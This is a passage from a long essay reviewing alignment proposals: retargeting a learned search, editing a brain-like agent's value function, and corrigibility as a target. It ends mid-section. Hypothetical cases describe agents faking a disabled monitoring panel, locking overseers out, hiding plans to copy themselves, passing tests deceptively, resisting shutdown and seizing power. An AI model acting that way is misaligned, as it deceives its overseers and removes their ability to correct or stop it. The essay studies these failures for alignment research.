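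The claim no longer holds for language models. In 2024 researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method of reinforcement learning without a critic, and the company went on to use it to train its reasoning model R1. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores them. The training algorithm then compares each score with the rest of the group:

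A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here r is the reward for one answer, and A, its advantage, determines how strongly training makes such an answer more or less likely. Suppose the model writes four answers to a mathematics problem, and only one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The group average serves as an estimate of the expected reward, which other methods train a critic to provide.

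A model trained in this way may become very capable without having a separate value function. Other methods used on language models do train a critic, but developers normally deploy only the actor. Byrnes can reply that his plan was always for brain-like agents. Herd's wider claim, that the plan suits most of the powerful reinforcement learners people are likely to build, has become harder to defend. For a language model without a critic, the designers could still change the reward during training or write the goal in words. If the model has learned to plan internally, they would have to find any goal it plans towards in its weights before they could replace it.

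## Wentworth's plan: retarget a search inside a trained network

John Wentworth proposed searching a trained network's weights for a planner it may have learned, then replacing that planner's goal with a better one. He called the strategy "Just Retarget the Search" and described it in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Herd groups it with Byrnes's plan.

Wentworth often saw alignment researchers describe a complicated training scheme and then add that it would work much better with great interpretability tools, which show what a network is computing internally. He responded that with tools that good, designers could skip the scheme and set the network's goal directly.

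### Two assumptions and three steps

Wentworth assumes that the network has an internal concept that would make a good alignment target, such as human values, the user's intent, or corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction). This assumption relies on some version of his natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that different learners arrive at much the same concepts.

He also assumes that the network has developed a general-purpose search, a process that can take many different goals and return a plan for each. He relies on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training may produce a network that runs its own optimization process. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer.

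If both assumptions hold, the designers take three steps.

1. They find the network's concept of the alignment target.
2. They find the search process.
3. They rewire the search, or set its input, so that it plans towards that concept.

Wentworth expected the real procedure to be messier. The first step would probably be more like writing the target in the network's own conceptual language than picking a concept from a list. Some targets may be hard to write that way, and he guessed that "user intention" would be easier than "human values". Designers would probably also have to retarget the search regularly during training, even while it was only partly formed, to avoid producing a misaligned AI before they retargeted it. He thought these details were relatively straightforward, which seems optimistic, since designers would have to recognise a search before it worked properly.

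### What the plan removes

Wentworth claims that retargeting "completely and totally eliminates" the inner alignment problem, because the designers set the goal themselves.

The outer alignment problem remains, because the designers still have to pick the target. Wentworth expected that aiming a superintelligence at an almost-right target would be fatal, so he didn't consider the plan robust enough for one. He wanted a target that would leave the AI open to correction if the designers' aim was slightly off. He thought the plan was probably fine for moderately intelligent systems, which were all that most competing schemes were meant to handle. But the system also has to be capable enough to keep the same target when its understanding of the world changes.

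Wentworth valued the plan mostly because it solves one hard part of alignment outright. He complained that other proposals move the hard part from one black box to another. For example, if one AI supervises another, someone still has to explain why the supervisor is trustworthy.

Wentworth accepted that either assumption could fail, but he argued that this would count against his plan less than it seems. If networks don't have humanlike concepts, most other schemes that need interpretability would also have serious problems. If networks don't develop a general search, they may not be very dangerous. This second argument assumes that dangerous intelligence requires such a search, which he suggested as a possibility.

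The plan has stayed much the same since. Retargeting the search is still the last step in *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly research update. He describes the plan as the median of many possible plans, and he spends most of his effort on understanding abstraction, which he thinks nearly all of them depend on.

### Planning without trying everything

Many readers of the proposal thought "search" meant generating complete plans and throwing away the bad ones, which Wentworth calls "babble and prune". Because this is so inefficient, they doubted that training would produce it. Wentworth wrote a follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), to explain that he meant something else.

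Wentworth's example is a busy person planning a trip to the grocery store. Her calendar is nearly full, but there are a dozen stores around town, so she looks for a gap in her calendar first and chooses the store later. Once she has a gap, she can pick a store near wherever she will be at that time. Then she remembers that frozen food has to go straight home, so she chooses a gap near the end of the day. She works with constraints, each of which rules out a huge number of plans at once, instead of writing out complete plans and rejecting them.

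Wentworth defines a general-purpose search by its input and output. It takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves that goal well. Someone can test the search by checking the plan's consequences against the goal, but the search itself may evaluate very few consequences while producing the plan.

Such a search can also call itself. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a path-finding program looks for routes from Los Angeles to places in between, such as Sacramento. Each is a smaller search problem, so the program can run the same process with different endpoints. A search that calls itself this way has to accept many goals, because each smaller problem has its own.

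One reader, Leon Lang, asked whether solving the pieces would still involve guessing. Wentworth replied that guessing is fine for small problems but becomes hopeless as the number of choices grows. He thinks most of the work is in breaking the large problem down. For example, if a plan involves ten decisions with ten options each, there are 10¹⁰ complete plans, but a planner that can settle the decisions one at a time only has to consider 100 options.

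### A maze without walls

A search also needs heuristics, which are rules of thumb about where to look first. Heuristics tend to be specialised. For example, straight-line distance helps with finding a road but not with moderating an online debate. If every new goal required new heuristics, a general-purpose search would be very slow or need retraining for each task.

Wentworth's answer is problem relaxation. The planner ignores some constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses that solution as a guide to the full problem. The shopper does this when she looks for a gap in her calendar and ignores everything else.

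A maze shows how it works in more detail. Suppose a robot moves one square at a time on a grid and uses A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard path-finding algorithm. For each square n that it could explore next, A* computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start to that square and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go. It explores the square with the lowest total first. To get the estimate, the robot pretends that the maze has no walls. The shortest path is then a straight line, and if the robot is at (x, y) and the exit is at (X, Y), its length is

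h = √((X − x)² + (Y − y)²)

Walls can only make the real route longer, so the estimate is never too high. This guarantees that A* will find a shortest route if there is one.

Suppose the robot starts at (0, 0) and the exit is at (3, 4). After two steps it could be at (0, 2) or (2, 0). The first square scores 2 + 3.6 = 5.6 and the second scores 2 + 4.1 = 6.1, so the robot explores from (0, 2). If the exit moves to (4, 0), the first square scores 2 + 4.5 = 6.5 and the second scores 2 + 2 = 4, so the robot explores from (2, 0). The robot doesn't have to learn anything new for the second search, because the heuristic takes the exit's coordinates as inputs and so works for any destination.

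Wentworth thinks most good heuristics likewise depend heavily on the environment and only slightly on the goal. A person short of time should first look for a gap in her calendar, whether she is planning a meeting, a workout or a holiday. The laws of physics, human laws and limited money also constrain almost everything she might try to do. He adds that distant parts of the world mostly affect each other through a few summary quantities, so controlling those quantities is useful for almost any goal. A planner can also store solutions to subproblems that keep coming up.

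A second robot might instead memorise the number of steps from every square to one exit. It would beat the first robot to that exit because it wouldn't have to search, but its numbers would be useless if someone moved the exit. Much of the argument over Wentworth's plan is about which of these two robots a trained network would resemble.

### Why training might produce a search

Wentworth argues that training favours compact solutions. If a solution uses only some of a network's parameters, the rest can vary without changing what the network does. Many parameter settings then implement that solution, so training is more likely to reach one of them. One planner that handles a thousand tasks uses fewer parameters than a thousand separate solutions, and a planner that can call itself on subproblems is even more useful. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, pointed out that agents in the real world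 often meet situations for which they can't have memorised an answer, and that if failure is fatal, only agents that can work out a new answer survive. Wentworth agreed that this was an important point he had left out.

Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, had argued the opposite. Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly making small adjustments to its weights to reduce error. Vendrov noted that the shortest program for a task is often very slow. The shortest program for sorting a list, for example, probably shuffles it at random until it is in order. Human programmers like short programs because they save the programmers' time. A neural network, however, has a fixed amount of computation for each output, and any it uses for search can't go toward better heuristics. He thought training might well produce "a diffuse bundle of heuristics"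 instead of search, except on tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as mazes that change every time.

Wentworth's follow-up moved Vendrov substantially towards expecting search. He found the existence of general methods for generating heuristics a strong argument. He still rejected the argument from compactness, because he thought training favours small weights rather than short descriptions. If large models contained compact solutions, he would expect developers to be able to shrink GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but they managed about a factor of two before performance collapsed. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, replied that preferring small weights and preferring simple solutions may be much the same thing, and that a factor of two was already a lot.

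Vendrov also thought the argument from recursion applied only to recurrent networks, which run the same layers repeatedly, and not to transformers, the design behind current language models. This objection is weaker for models that write out their reasoning before answering. Each word they write becomes part of their next input, so the same weights run thousands of times on a single problem.

### Who proposes the plans?

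In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, called the plan an interesting baseline but said he preferred the complicated schemes. They don't require the network to contain a retargetable search, and they can use weak interpretability tools. One such scheme is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. A debater that can show only that certain neurons are active in its opponent can still warn the judge that the opponent is thinking about synthesizing pathogens. Retargeting can't use a partial finding like this. Wentworth agreed that these were the right points to argue about.

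Shah thought a retargetable search was unlikely to emerge. He gave the idea a low probability to begin with because it makes a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and he found the arguments for it fairly weak. He also thought search would take too much computation. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then whatever process proposed those plans would already have ruled out most of the alternatives.

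Suppose a network trained to run a profitable company generates ten ways to make money and picks the best. The designers find the part that makes the final choice and retarget it to human flourishing. The network now picks whichever of its ten money-making plans is best for people, but it may never generate the kind of plan a charity would have started with.

Wentworth was puzzled that Shah seemed to assume all search is brute force, since A* is not. Shah replied that he knew A* well, and that it made the plan harder to carry out because the designers would have to change the heuristic as well as the goal. It was unclear how they would do that, even if they had chosen the right goal. Wentworth answered with the maze example, where the heuristic comes from relaxing the problem and works for any destination. This is a good answer if networks generate their heuristics as they need them, but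 Shah's objection still holds if they have learned heuristics that fit only the goal they trained on.

### Stockfish and the pawns

Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, which combines a search with specialised heuristics for estimating whether a position is likely to win. Someone could change the search's goal to, say, having as many pawns as possible. But the heuristics would no longer be a good guide to which moves to consider, and someone would have to recompute the tables of solved endgames. Finding equally good heuristics for pawns would probably take a separate learning process.

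The commenter concluded that an AI with a concept of human values could still be bad at predicting how its actions affect those values in the long run. The loss could be enormous, because good heuristics tend to multiply a program's speed. For example, shuffling 20 items at random until they are sorted takes more than 10¹⁸ shuffles on average. Quicksort, a standard method that exploits the problem's structure, needs about 70 comparisons.

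Wentworth largely accepted that training pushes AIs towards specialised heuristics, but replied that specialised AIs wouldn't be AGIs, and that AGIs pose most of the danger. The commenter answered that even general agents are much better at some things than others. For example, people could devote themselves to building large iron cubes, but they are far better at seeking status.

A third participant thought this mattered only if the retargeted AIs had to compete with others that hadn't been retargeted. In their view, good enough tools would probably let people retarget all the important AIs, which would then serve human values inefficiently but well enough. The first commenter thought that even moderate competition would be a problem, because the gap could be as large as the one between modern deep learning and the methods it replaced.

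Wentworth's reply shows that a general agent could pursue the new goal to some extent, but not that it would pursue it well. How well it does so may matter a great deal for a goal like human flourishing. A retargeted Stockfish could learn to protect its pawns by playing millions of games against itself, but an agent can't practise improving a civilisation that way.

Someone else suggested that if developers could detect a search and read its goal, they could instead rerun training, adjusting it until the search had the goal they wanted. Each attempt might not require a full run, since the goal might settle well before training ends. This would be expensive, but the network would develop its heuristics around the right goal from the start.

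### Changing only the outermost goal

Shah also asked what the designers would change. He could imagine a network that uses search as a subroutine, where the rest of the network generates useful subgoals, passes them to the search and acts on the results. He could also imagine a network that is one big search with a single built-in goal, but then he saw no reason for the search to stay general, because training would fill it with shortcuts for that goal.

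The subroutine version puzzled him more. Some part of the network selects which goals to pass to the search, and he asked whether the designers would remove that part and wire in human values permanently. If a network could work well that way, why hadn't training already wired in the goal of getting reward?

Wentworth said that he had roughly the subroutine version in mind, though he expected the search to choose many of the subgoals itself. He proposed that the designers change only the "outermost call". In the road trip, the outermost call finds a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, and the inner calls find routes to places on the way. To send the program to Vancouver instead, the designers would replace only the outermost destination, so the program could still choose its own stops and plan how to reach them. If they replaced the destination in every call, the program could no longer plan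 a route to Sacramento, because that call would return a route to Vancouver too. When Shah asked about training, Wentworth answered that a search keeps its ability to take new goals because its inner calls depend on it.

The exchange ended in partial agreement. Shah accepted that a trained network could plausibly work this way, and he saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail in such a network. He conceded that his argument that search is inefficient didn't clearly apply to it, and said the main thing he hadn't considered was recursion. He still expected to find more problems in the details, since he wasn't sure where such a network would store its concepts. He also expected real systems to be tuned much more closely to their training tasks and to rely less on search.

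Wentworth's answer makes the second step of his plan harder. The same weights may handle outer and inner calls, so the designers have to find both where the network searches and what sets the goal that all the other goals serve.

### Could someone retarget an adult human?

Shah asked Wentworth whether someone who completely understood an adult's brain, and could edit it, could easily retarget the adult's search. Shah expected not. Wentworth thought it would basically work, though the result would be quite different from a normal human.

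His evidence was the job of Benito, who helped run LessWrong, the online forum where Wentworth published his posts. Over a couple of years, Benito had to prototype an office, find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and organise April Fools' jokes. He did most of these things decently despite doing them only once, so his planning clearly accepts new goals. Wentworth added that most people rarely use this ability and mostly act out of habit, whereas someone with a hardwired target would pursue it single-mindedly.

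The example shows that people can take on temporary goals. Benito presumably found housing for 13 people because it was his job, and he had his own reasons for keeping the job. A retargeted agent would have to hold its new goal permanently.

Readers of *The Plan* discussed this difference. One thought that after about a century of research, someone might be able to edit a person to work on a chosen mathematics problem for ten minutes, but that fifty years would be harder. Suppose the edited person is a mathematician alone on a desert island with plenty of supplies. Eventually she asks herself why she is still working on the problem. The editors can't easily remove her ability to ask that, because solving a hard problem depends on asking which questions are worth pursuing. They could give her false memories of someone who will reward her for the solution. But if they can make such a person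 believable, they can probably offer her a real reward without editing her brain.

Another reader was more hopeful, because people can easily work out what they would do if they had completely different goals, and can plan for those goals almost as well as for their own. An edit that started this kind of thinking and kept it going would redirect a good deal of planning ability. After a few more hours of thought, the sceptic became somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, but still doubted that a simple edit could keep working for decades.

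The island objection also applies to Byrnes's plan, but an agent that values human flourishing far above everything else should, like the moon lover, usually come back to it when it questions its goals. The mathematician's editors have a harder job because her values are spread over many drives, habits and principles, most of which they haven't changed.

### When programmers build the search

In 2022, before publishing his own plan, Byrnes commented that Wentworth's strategy also works if programmers build the retargetable search themselves instead of relying on it to emerge by itself. They would build one in brain-like AGI or almost any other model-based reinforcement learner.

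| | Wentworth's network | Byrnes and Herd's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who built the planner | Nobody; it emerged in training | Programmers, though the agent learns what to plan with |
| Where the goal sits | In whatever sets the outermost goal of the search | In the values the critic gives to concepts |
| What interpretability must find | The target concept, the search and its outermost goal | The target concept |
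| What else must change | Heuristics and habits that fit the old goal | Old values, habits of thought, and any reward that would undo the edit |
| What stays unsolved | Whether such a search exists, which target to choose, and how it applies to new situations | Whether anyone will build such an agent, which target to choose, and how it applies to new situations |

With an explicit value function, designers can skip most of Wentworth's second step. *Searching for Search* (2022) points out that people can give clear examples of search algorithms but don't really know what search is in general, or which algorithms to expect in a neural network. That makes a search algorithm hard to find among billions of weights. Programmers who have built a critic know where it is and can read the value it gives to each plan.

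They also don't have to look for an outermost call, because the critic scores every thought, whether it concerns the final goal or a small chore. The drawback is that a chore such as recharging keeps its value in the critic and may compete with the final goal. A recursive search avoids this because it drops each subgoal once it has solved it, so the route to Sacramento has no value after the trip.

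The Stockfish objection applies to both plans. A critic's stored values are heuristics for what the agent wanted before, like memorised distances to one exit of a maze, and many of them are wrong after the edit. Byrnes proposes letting them fade while the agent learns new ones, which amounts to the separate learning process that the commenter predicted. Shah's point about which component proposes the plans also applies. The actor has learned to suggest thoughts that scored well under the old values, and the edited critic can only choose among those suggestions. The world model remains valid, because its predictions about what leads to what don't depend on what the agent wants.

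Both plans also need the right concept. *The pointer resolution problem* (2024) warns that an AI may well have concepts for the things people care about, but these could be very fuzzy. In his comment, Byrnes adds the problem of how a concept should apply in situations unlike any the agent has met.

The designers also have to distinguish the agent's own intentions from its ideas about other people's intentions. Recording its activity while it watches a film of someone helping a stranger may reveal how it represents helping in general, but no film will show which units are active when the agent itself intends to help.

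## Whether human control is the right concept to value

The designers of a brain-like agent would have to choose which concept to give a high value. Byrnes uses human flourishing as his example. Herd would rather have the agent follow instructions, and Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks its only goal should be to stay open to human correction.

The choice matters most when people and the agent disagree. An agent that values flourishing acts on its own judgement of what is good for people, so it might refuse to build a bioweapon, but it might also refuse to shut down. A corrigible agent, in the narrow sense that MIRI uses, lets people shut it down or change its goals. It repairs its off switch if the switch breaks, and it doesn't press the switch itself or persuade anyone else to.

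Herd calls his own target "do what I mean and check". He compares the agent to a good employee whose boss asks for higher sales of one product. The employee doesn't increase those sales by taking them from the company's other products, because the boss probably wouldn't want that. He also doesn't cancel the boss's appointments without asking, even if he is certain that the boss longs for a holiday. Such an agent learns what people usually mean by their words and wants to do that, rather than trying to work out what they want deep down.

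### Herd's case for following instructions

Herd argued in 2024 that developers would probably try to build an instruction-following AGI first, and that this was wiser than trying to give an AGI human values. Nobody knows how to describe everything an independent AGI should do in the far future. If an AGI follows instructions instead, people can start with uses they agree on and leave the harder questions for later. Wentworth guessed in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that user intention would be easier to express than human values, which supports Herd's argument.

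Herd also expects people to use a partly successful agent to correct their own mistakes. They can tell it to answer truthfully, ask how it would interpret various commands, and shut it down for re-engineering if they don't like the answers. They would repeat this as the agent became more capable. Herd thought 2024 language models understood what people meant more than 90% of the time, and that careful questioning might make this good enough.

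If an agent misreads one instruction in ten, and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 65% chance of misreading at least one instruction in a series of ten. If asking first catches nine out of ten misreadings, the chance that it acts on at least one falls to about 10%.

The method needs time, so Herd assumes that AI will take months or years to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The method also fails if the agent is already deceiving people, since "tell me the truth" is only another instruction. An agent that took obedience to an extreme might kill its overseer after the first instruction so that nobody could interrupt the work, or seize power so that it could carry out any later order. Wanting to follow future orders also gives it a reason not to shut down. Herd hopes that people would discover such misunderstandings by asking the agent about them while it was still too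 weak to act on them.

By 2025, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he had become less confident that this kind of alignment would be easy but more confident that developers would try it. He thought it was already their main target.

An obedient AGI leaves power with whoever gives it orders. Herd thinks people will most likely solve the technical problem and then fail to manage the result. He wouldn't want to be one of the people an AGI obeys, because others would have a reason to attack him.

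### Why Byrnes uses flourishing

Byrnes chose flourishing partly because it is fairly easy to match to real situations. He contrasts it with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for, roughly, what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. In Byrnes's mind, the things most similar to CEV are philosophical blog posts and thought experiments. Given a description of a future, he would have no idea whether it maximized CEV. An agent with a similar concept could give high scores to plans that resemble moral philosophy.

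A reader had suggested a more exact target, increasing the total well-being of all sentient beings, weighted by how conscious they are. Byrnes liked the sound of it but considered it a thought with several steps, whereas his plan needs a concept that the agent stores as one unit. Herd's target may have the same problem, because it combines doing what someone means with checking first. The agent might have a single concept of a good assistant that covers both, but designers would have to find out whether it does.

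Making an agent value human flourishing has drawbacks too. Byrnes admits that the agent might stop people from changing themselves in ways that no longer fit its concept of a human, and he has no solution. An agent that valued a slightly wrong concept of flourishing would also probably resist having that concept corrected.

### Recording a sincere intention

Byrnes gives two reasons for not using "I am being corrigible and helpful" as his example. He is slightly sceptical that people should aim for a docile helper at all, and he sees a "first-person problem" with any target that concerns the agent's own motives.

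Designers can use a video to identify an agent's concept of flourishing, but to record its concept of "I am being corrigible", they would have to catch the agent being sincerely corrigible. Without very good interpretability tools, they can't tell when it is.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent for its access codes and it hands them over. It may want the engineer to be able to stop it, or it may plan to copy itself elsewhere later and expect a refusal to arouse suspicion. The engineer can't tell which from the behaviour alone. If the agent is deceptive, and the designers record its activity and give that activity a high value, they may teach it to value winning people's trust for a hidden purpose. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because a deceptive agent has the same reason to pass each one. A fake opportunity to escape might expose it, but only if it didn't suspect a test.

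Herd's imaginary surgeons avoid part of this problem, because their patient can think about obeying them without being obedient. But the surgeons still can't be sure that he is thinking of himself obeying, rather than of obedient people in general. The methods for locating concepts would have to distinguish the two.

The concept "the humans are in control" avoids more of the problem because it describes people, and an agent can see examples of it in films. But designers would still need to know what the agent takes "in control" to mean, and when it thinks people have to be in control.

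### Control at the end, or all the way through

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), Byrnes distinguishes preferences about the future state of the world, such as wanting there to be lots of paperclips, from other preferences. An agent with the first kind of preference judges a plan by the state of the world after the plan ends, usually long after. Other preferences can depend on what happens during the plan. For example, someone who wants to go to a football game wants to set out, watch the match and enjoy what comes afterwards, and thinks of these as parts of one idea.

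Human control can be valued as an eventual outcome or as a condition that holds throughout a plan. An agent that wants humans to "ultimately wind up in control" could take power from them now and give it back much later. An agent that wants humans to "remain in control" can't, because that plan includes a period when they have no control. Byrnes proposes valuing the second concept. In his 2021 sketch, an agent scores each plan on how many paperclips it will lead to and on how well it fits the idea that humans will remain in control, then combines the two scores.

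An example shows how much the two versions can differ. An agent runs a chemical plant, and its overseers watch it through a monitoring system. One overseer asks the agent to switch off the monitoring system for a day so that technicians can repair it. The agent believes the technicians are careless and that a bad repair could leave people unable to stop the agent later. It considers three plans.

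- *Comply.* It warns the overseer about the technicians, then switches the system off and lets them work.
- *Lock out.* It locks everyone out of the control room for a day, does the repair itself, and then unlocks the doors.
- *Pretend.* It makes the control panel show that the system is off, gives the technicians a disconnected part to work on, and secretly does the repair.

The numbers below are invented. The outcome score is the agent's estimated chance that people will be in control a year from now. The plan score measures, from 0 to 1, how well the whole plan fits the idea of humans remaining in control.

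| | Outcome score | Plan score |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Lock out | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Pretend | 0.97 | 0.20 |

An agent that values the outcome locks people out. It does want them to be in control next year, and it gives up one day of their control to make that more likely. If the overseers have installed a manual override, a lockout would probably start a fight, and the lockout's score falls to 0.85. The agent then prefers to pretend to obey. The overseers give an order and the panel shows that the agent has carried it out, but their decision has had no effect.

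The agent could use the same reasoning every day. If it thinks people are likely to make mistakes whenever they hold power, and it cares about a date far enough ahead, it can keep putting off giving power back.

An agent that values the plan will comply. It has the same beliefs about the technicians and predicts the same consequences, but it gives a low score to any plan that involves overruling people.

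This depends on the agent having a good concept of control. If it learned the concept from films of people sitting at panels and giving orders, *Pretend* would look almost perfect and might score 0.96, more than *Comply*. The agent also has to understand that people in control may weaken their own oversight. Otherwise it might refuse to switch off the monitoring because less monitoring looks like less control. One reader of Byrnes's post worried that an agent with this preference would seize power to create a future in which humans had to remain in control.

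Byrnes said he wouldn't bet his life on "the humans remain in control" being exactly the right concept. He suggested combining it with others, such as "I'm being helpful" or "I'm behaving in a way that my programmers intended". These additions might rule out the fake panel, but they are about the agent's own motives, so designers would face the first-person problem again.

### Would a corrigible agent be unstable or weak?

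Yudkowsky has argued that corrigibility is "anti-natural", meaning it goes against the way capable agents tend to think. One argument behind this is about consistency. Yudkowsky imagines a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap his onion pizza for pineapple, another to swap pineapple for mushroom, and another to swap mushroom back to pineapple. He can keep paying forever. An agent that wastes resources like this has a reason to adopt a consistent ranking of future states. But an agent that only cares about future states will usually resist being shut down, because it can't bring about the future it wants while it is off.

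Byrnes replies that the customer loses only if he cares which pizza he ends up with. If he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth, he has paid a little for entertainment. A preference about what happens along the way can therefore look irrational to someone who assumes only the result matters.

Earlier attempts to design a corrigible agent had serious problems. Stuart Armstrong's "indifference" method makes an AI indifferent to whether anyone presses its off switch, but as Byrnes understands it, such an AI wouldn't repair a broken switch. Another idea is to make the AI prefer whatever future its overseer would prefer. That AI might resist shutdown, take the overseer's brain apart to learn exactly what he prefers, and then create that future without him. MIRI researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

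Byrnes thought these attempts had failed because they relied on preferences about future states. A commenter pointed out that several of the papers had used preferences over whole histories, including the agent's actions. Byrnes accepted the correction and admitted he hadn't read the indifference paper. This weakens his explanation of why the earlier work failed, though he still thinks the researchers expected powerful AI to care purely about the long-term future.

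Byrnes argues that if a clever agent considered editing away its own corrigibility, the plan would score badly by its current values. He gives the same answer to the worries that the agent would deceive itself or build a successor that doesn't obey people. He acknowledges that this argument doesn't cover an agent that changes itself by accident.

Byrnes also doubts that corrigibility would make an agent useless. People care about both results and how they get them, and they still invented rocket engines. An agent that cares only about paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about human control, but he thinks any restraint puts an agent at a disadvantage, including a restraint against removing all the oxygen from the atmosphere.

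In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith questions whether an AI's motives need to survive extreme pressure. He argues that designers don't have to build AIs whose long-term goals people would be happy to see pursued as hard as possible. He mainly means AIs with intermediate abilities, which could help with safety research. His argument is somewhat reassuring for Herd, who also wants help from such systems, but it applies less to an agent that eventually becomes far more capable than its overseers.

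In the comments on *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, a more persistent critic asked Byrnes to describe a very simple environment and define "the humans remain in control" mathematically. The critic said that MIRI had worked on corrigibility harder and more concretely than Byrnes had, and that its failure was evidence that the problem is difficult. He also suspected that if the agent's concept of control were inconsistent, the part of the agent that cared about results would exploit the inconsistency and end up making most of the decisions.

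Byrnes answered that he couldn't write down "going to the football game" as mathematics either, yet human brains use the concept easily. He had meant only to rebut the claim that this line of research was hopeless. He compared this to rebutting a supposed proof that a strategy can't solve a famous mathematical problem, which doesn't require knowing how to make the strategy work. He added that he had become somewhat more sceptical of the direction over the previous two years. His football example shows that a mind can act on a loose concept. But people don't usually optimize for such a concept as hard as a superhuman planner might, so the critic's second worry remains.

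Carey and Everitt (2023) developed part of the mathematics in *Human Control*. They formally defined shutdown instructability, a kind of corrigibility in which an agent follows its overseer's instructions without influencing the overseer inappropriately. They proved that it leads to appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. Designers could use a definition like this to check what they want, but they would still have to find a learned concept that matches it.

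### Corrigibility as the only goal

Harms thinks it is a mistake to balance control against another goal, as Byrnes's sketch does. In *0. CAST* (2024), he proposes corrigibility as the agent's single target. If its overseers want coffee or a cure for a disease, the agent provides it because doing what they ask is part of being corrigible, and it has no separate desire for either.

The chemical plant example shows how a mixture can go wrong. Suppose the agent also values production, which stops for a day if it complies. The production scores are 0.6 for *Comply* and 1 for each of the other plans. With equal weights, *Comply* gets (0.6 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.775 and beats *Pretend*, which gets (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6. If control has a weight of only 0.2, *Comply* gets 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.67 and *Pretend* gets 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. The agent deceives its overseers whenever the weight on control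 is below about 0.35. The designers might not know the threshold, and it would change whenever more production was at stake.

Harms also thinks corrigibility is unusual because most goals lead an agent to resist having them changed, and corrigibility doesn't. For example, an agent that wants paperclips and staples in a ratio of 60 to 40 will resist losing its interest in staples, even if it is making only paperclips at the moment. A nearly corrigible agent should mostly accept changes, including changes that make it more corrigible. Harms compares this to a ball that lands somewhere in a basin and rolls to the bottom. He thinks human values lack this property, because an agent that has learned them slightly wrong will defend its version. He also considers corrigibility much simpler than human values, so training is more likely to get close to it.

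His agent would do almost anything for its principal, the person or group it answers to. If the principal told it to build a bioweapon, the agent would check several times that the principal understood the consequences, and then build it.

In November 2025, Harms published a list of serious flaws in his own proposal. The worst was in his attempt to measure human power mathematically. Leaving out some detail, the formula was the average of

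v(what happens if the person acts on v) − v(what happens if the person acts on their real values)

where v is a set of values drawn at random. The AI was supposed to maximize this difference, which seemed to require making people's actions count. Suppose it gives people whatever their actions call for. The first term might be worth 10 and the second 0, for a difference of 10. But the AI can do better by ruining the world whenever people act on their real values. If the ruined world is worth −100, the difference is 10 − (−100) = 110. People normally act on their real values, so the AI would normally ruin the world.

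Harms abandoned the formula. As far as he could tell, none of the researchers who read his work had noticed the error, which shows how easily a plausible account of human control can go wrong. The error doesn't directly affect a plan that uses a learned concept instead of an equation, and Harms had already suggested that learning from data might be safer than trusting his mathematics.

He also came to think that the basin metaphor made the task look too easy. A small change to a network might make a large difference to its corrigibility, and making a nearly corrigible AI fully corrigible might require a completely different design. He expected tests to stop revealing problems long before the agent was reliably corrigible, because developers would remove the visible signs without removing the cause. They would need a much better theory of minds to know what else to look for. Harms still considers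 corrigibility the best target available, but thinks it would almost certainly be wiser not to build AGI yet. Jeremy Gillen, who used to work at MIRI, debated him that month in *AI Corrigibility Debate*. Gillen doubts that aiming for corrigibility would make a superintelligence behave any better on an early attempt.

Harms's proposal fits Byrnes's plan in one respect, because Byrnes would lower the value of everything except the target. But useful steps such as recharging later acquire value of their own. By Harms's reasoning, each is a small competing goal, and a busy agent could have thousands.

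### What would settle the choice

In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025, Harms said there was essentially no empirical work on corrigibility as a single target. Researchers could start with pairs of small agents, giving one agent in each pair only corrigibility as a target and the other corrigibility plus a task, and then try to change both. If Harms is right, the first agent should resist less, and its remaining faults should shrink as people correct them. The results would be only indirect evidence about brain-like AGI, but if these predictions repeatedly failed in small agents, it would be hard to rely on the basin.

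The first-person problem needs a different experiment. Researchers could train some agents to cooperate sincerely and others to cooperate only while watched, then test whether a concept detector can tell them apart in situations it wasn't trained on. If it can't, designers probably shouldn't use "I am being corrigible", because they couldn't check that they had recorded the right concept. They could still use flourishing or "the humans remain in control". That choice would depend on how the agent scores plans like the fake control panel and whether designers can expect to correct the agent later. If they get only one attempt, human control loses much of its advantage over flourishing.

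None of this would settle whom the agent should obey. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024), which restates Harms's proposal for a wider audience, treats corrigibility as a way to gain time while smarter minds help people evaluate longer-term strategies. It calls the question of which humans may correct the AI important but does not answer it. A sympathetic reviewer of Harms's work still worries that corrigible AI would give too much power to a few people. He can imagine that, if several groups have well-aligned AIs, AIs with written principles of their own would lead to a better world.

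## Whether the concept can be found in an unlabelled world model

The designers have to find a concept in the agent's world model before they can give it a value. Nothing in the model is labelled, so they would see only a long list of numbers, the activations of the model's units, changing from moment to moment. If the concept is human flourishing, they would have to work out which pattern of activations represents it, and then check that the pattern doesn't represent something else that tends to occur alongside it.

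### How to look for a concept

Researchers already look for concepts in smaller networks. Applied to Byrnes's agent, the usual procedure would go like this.

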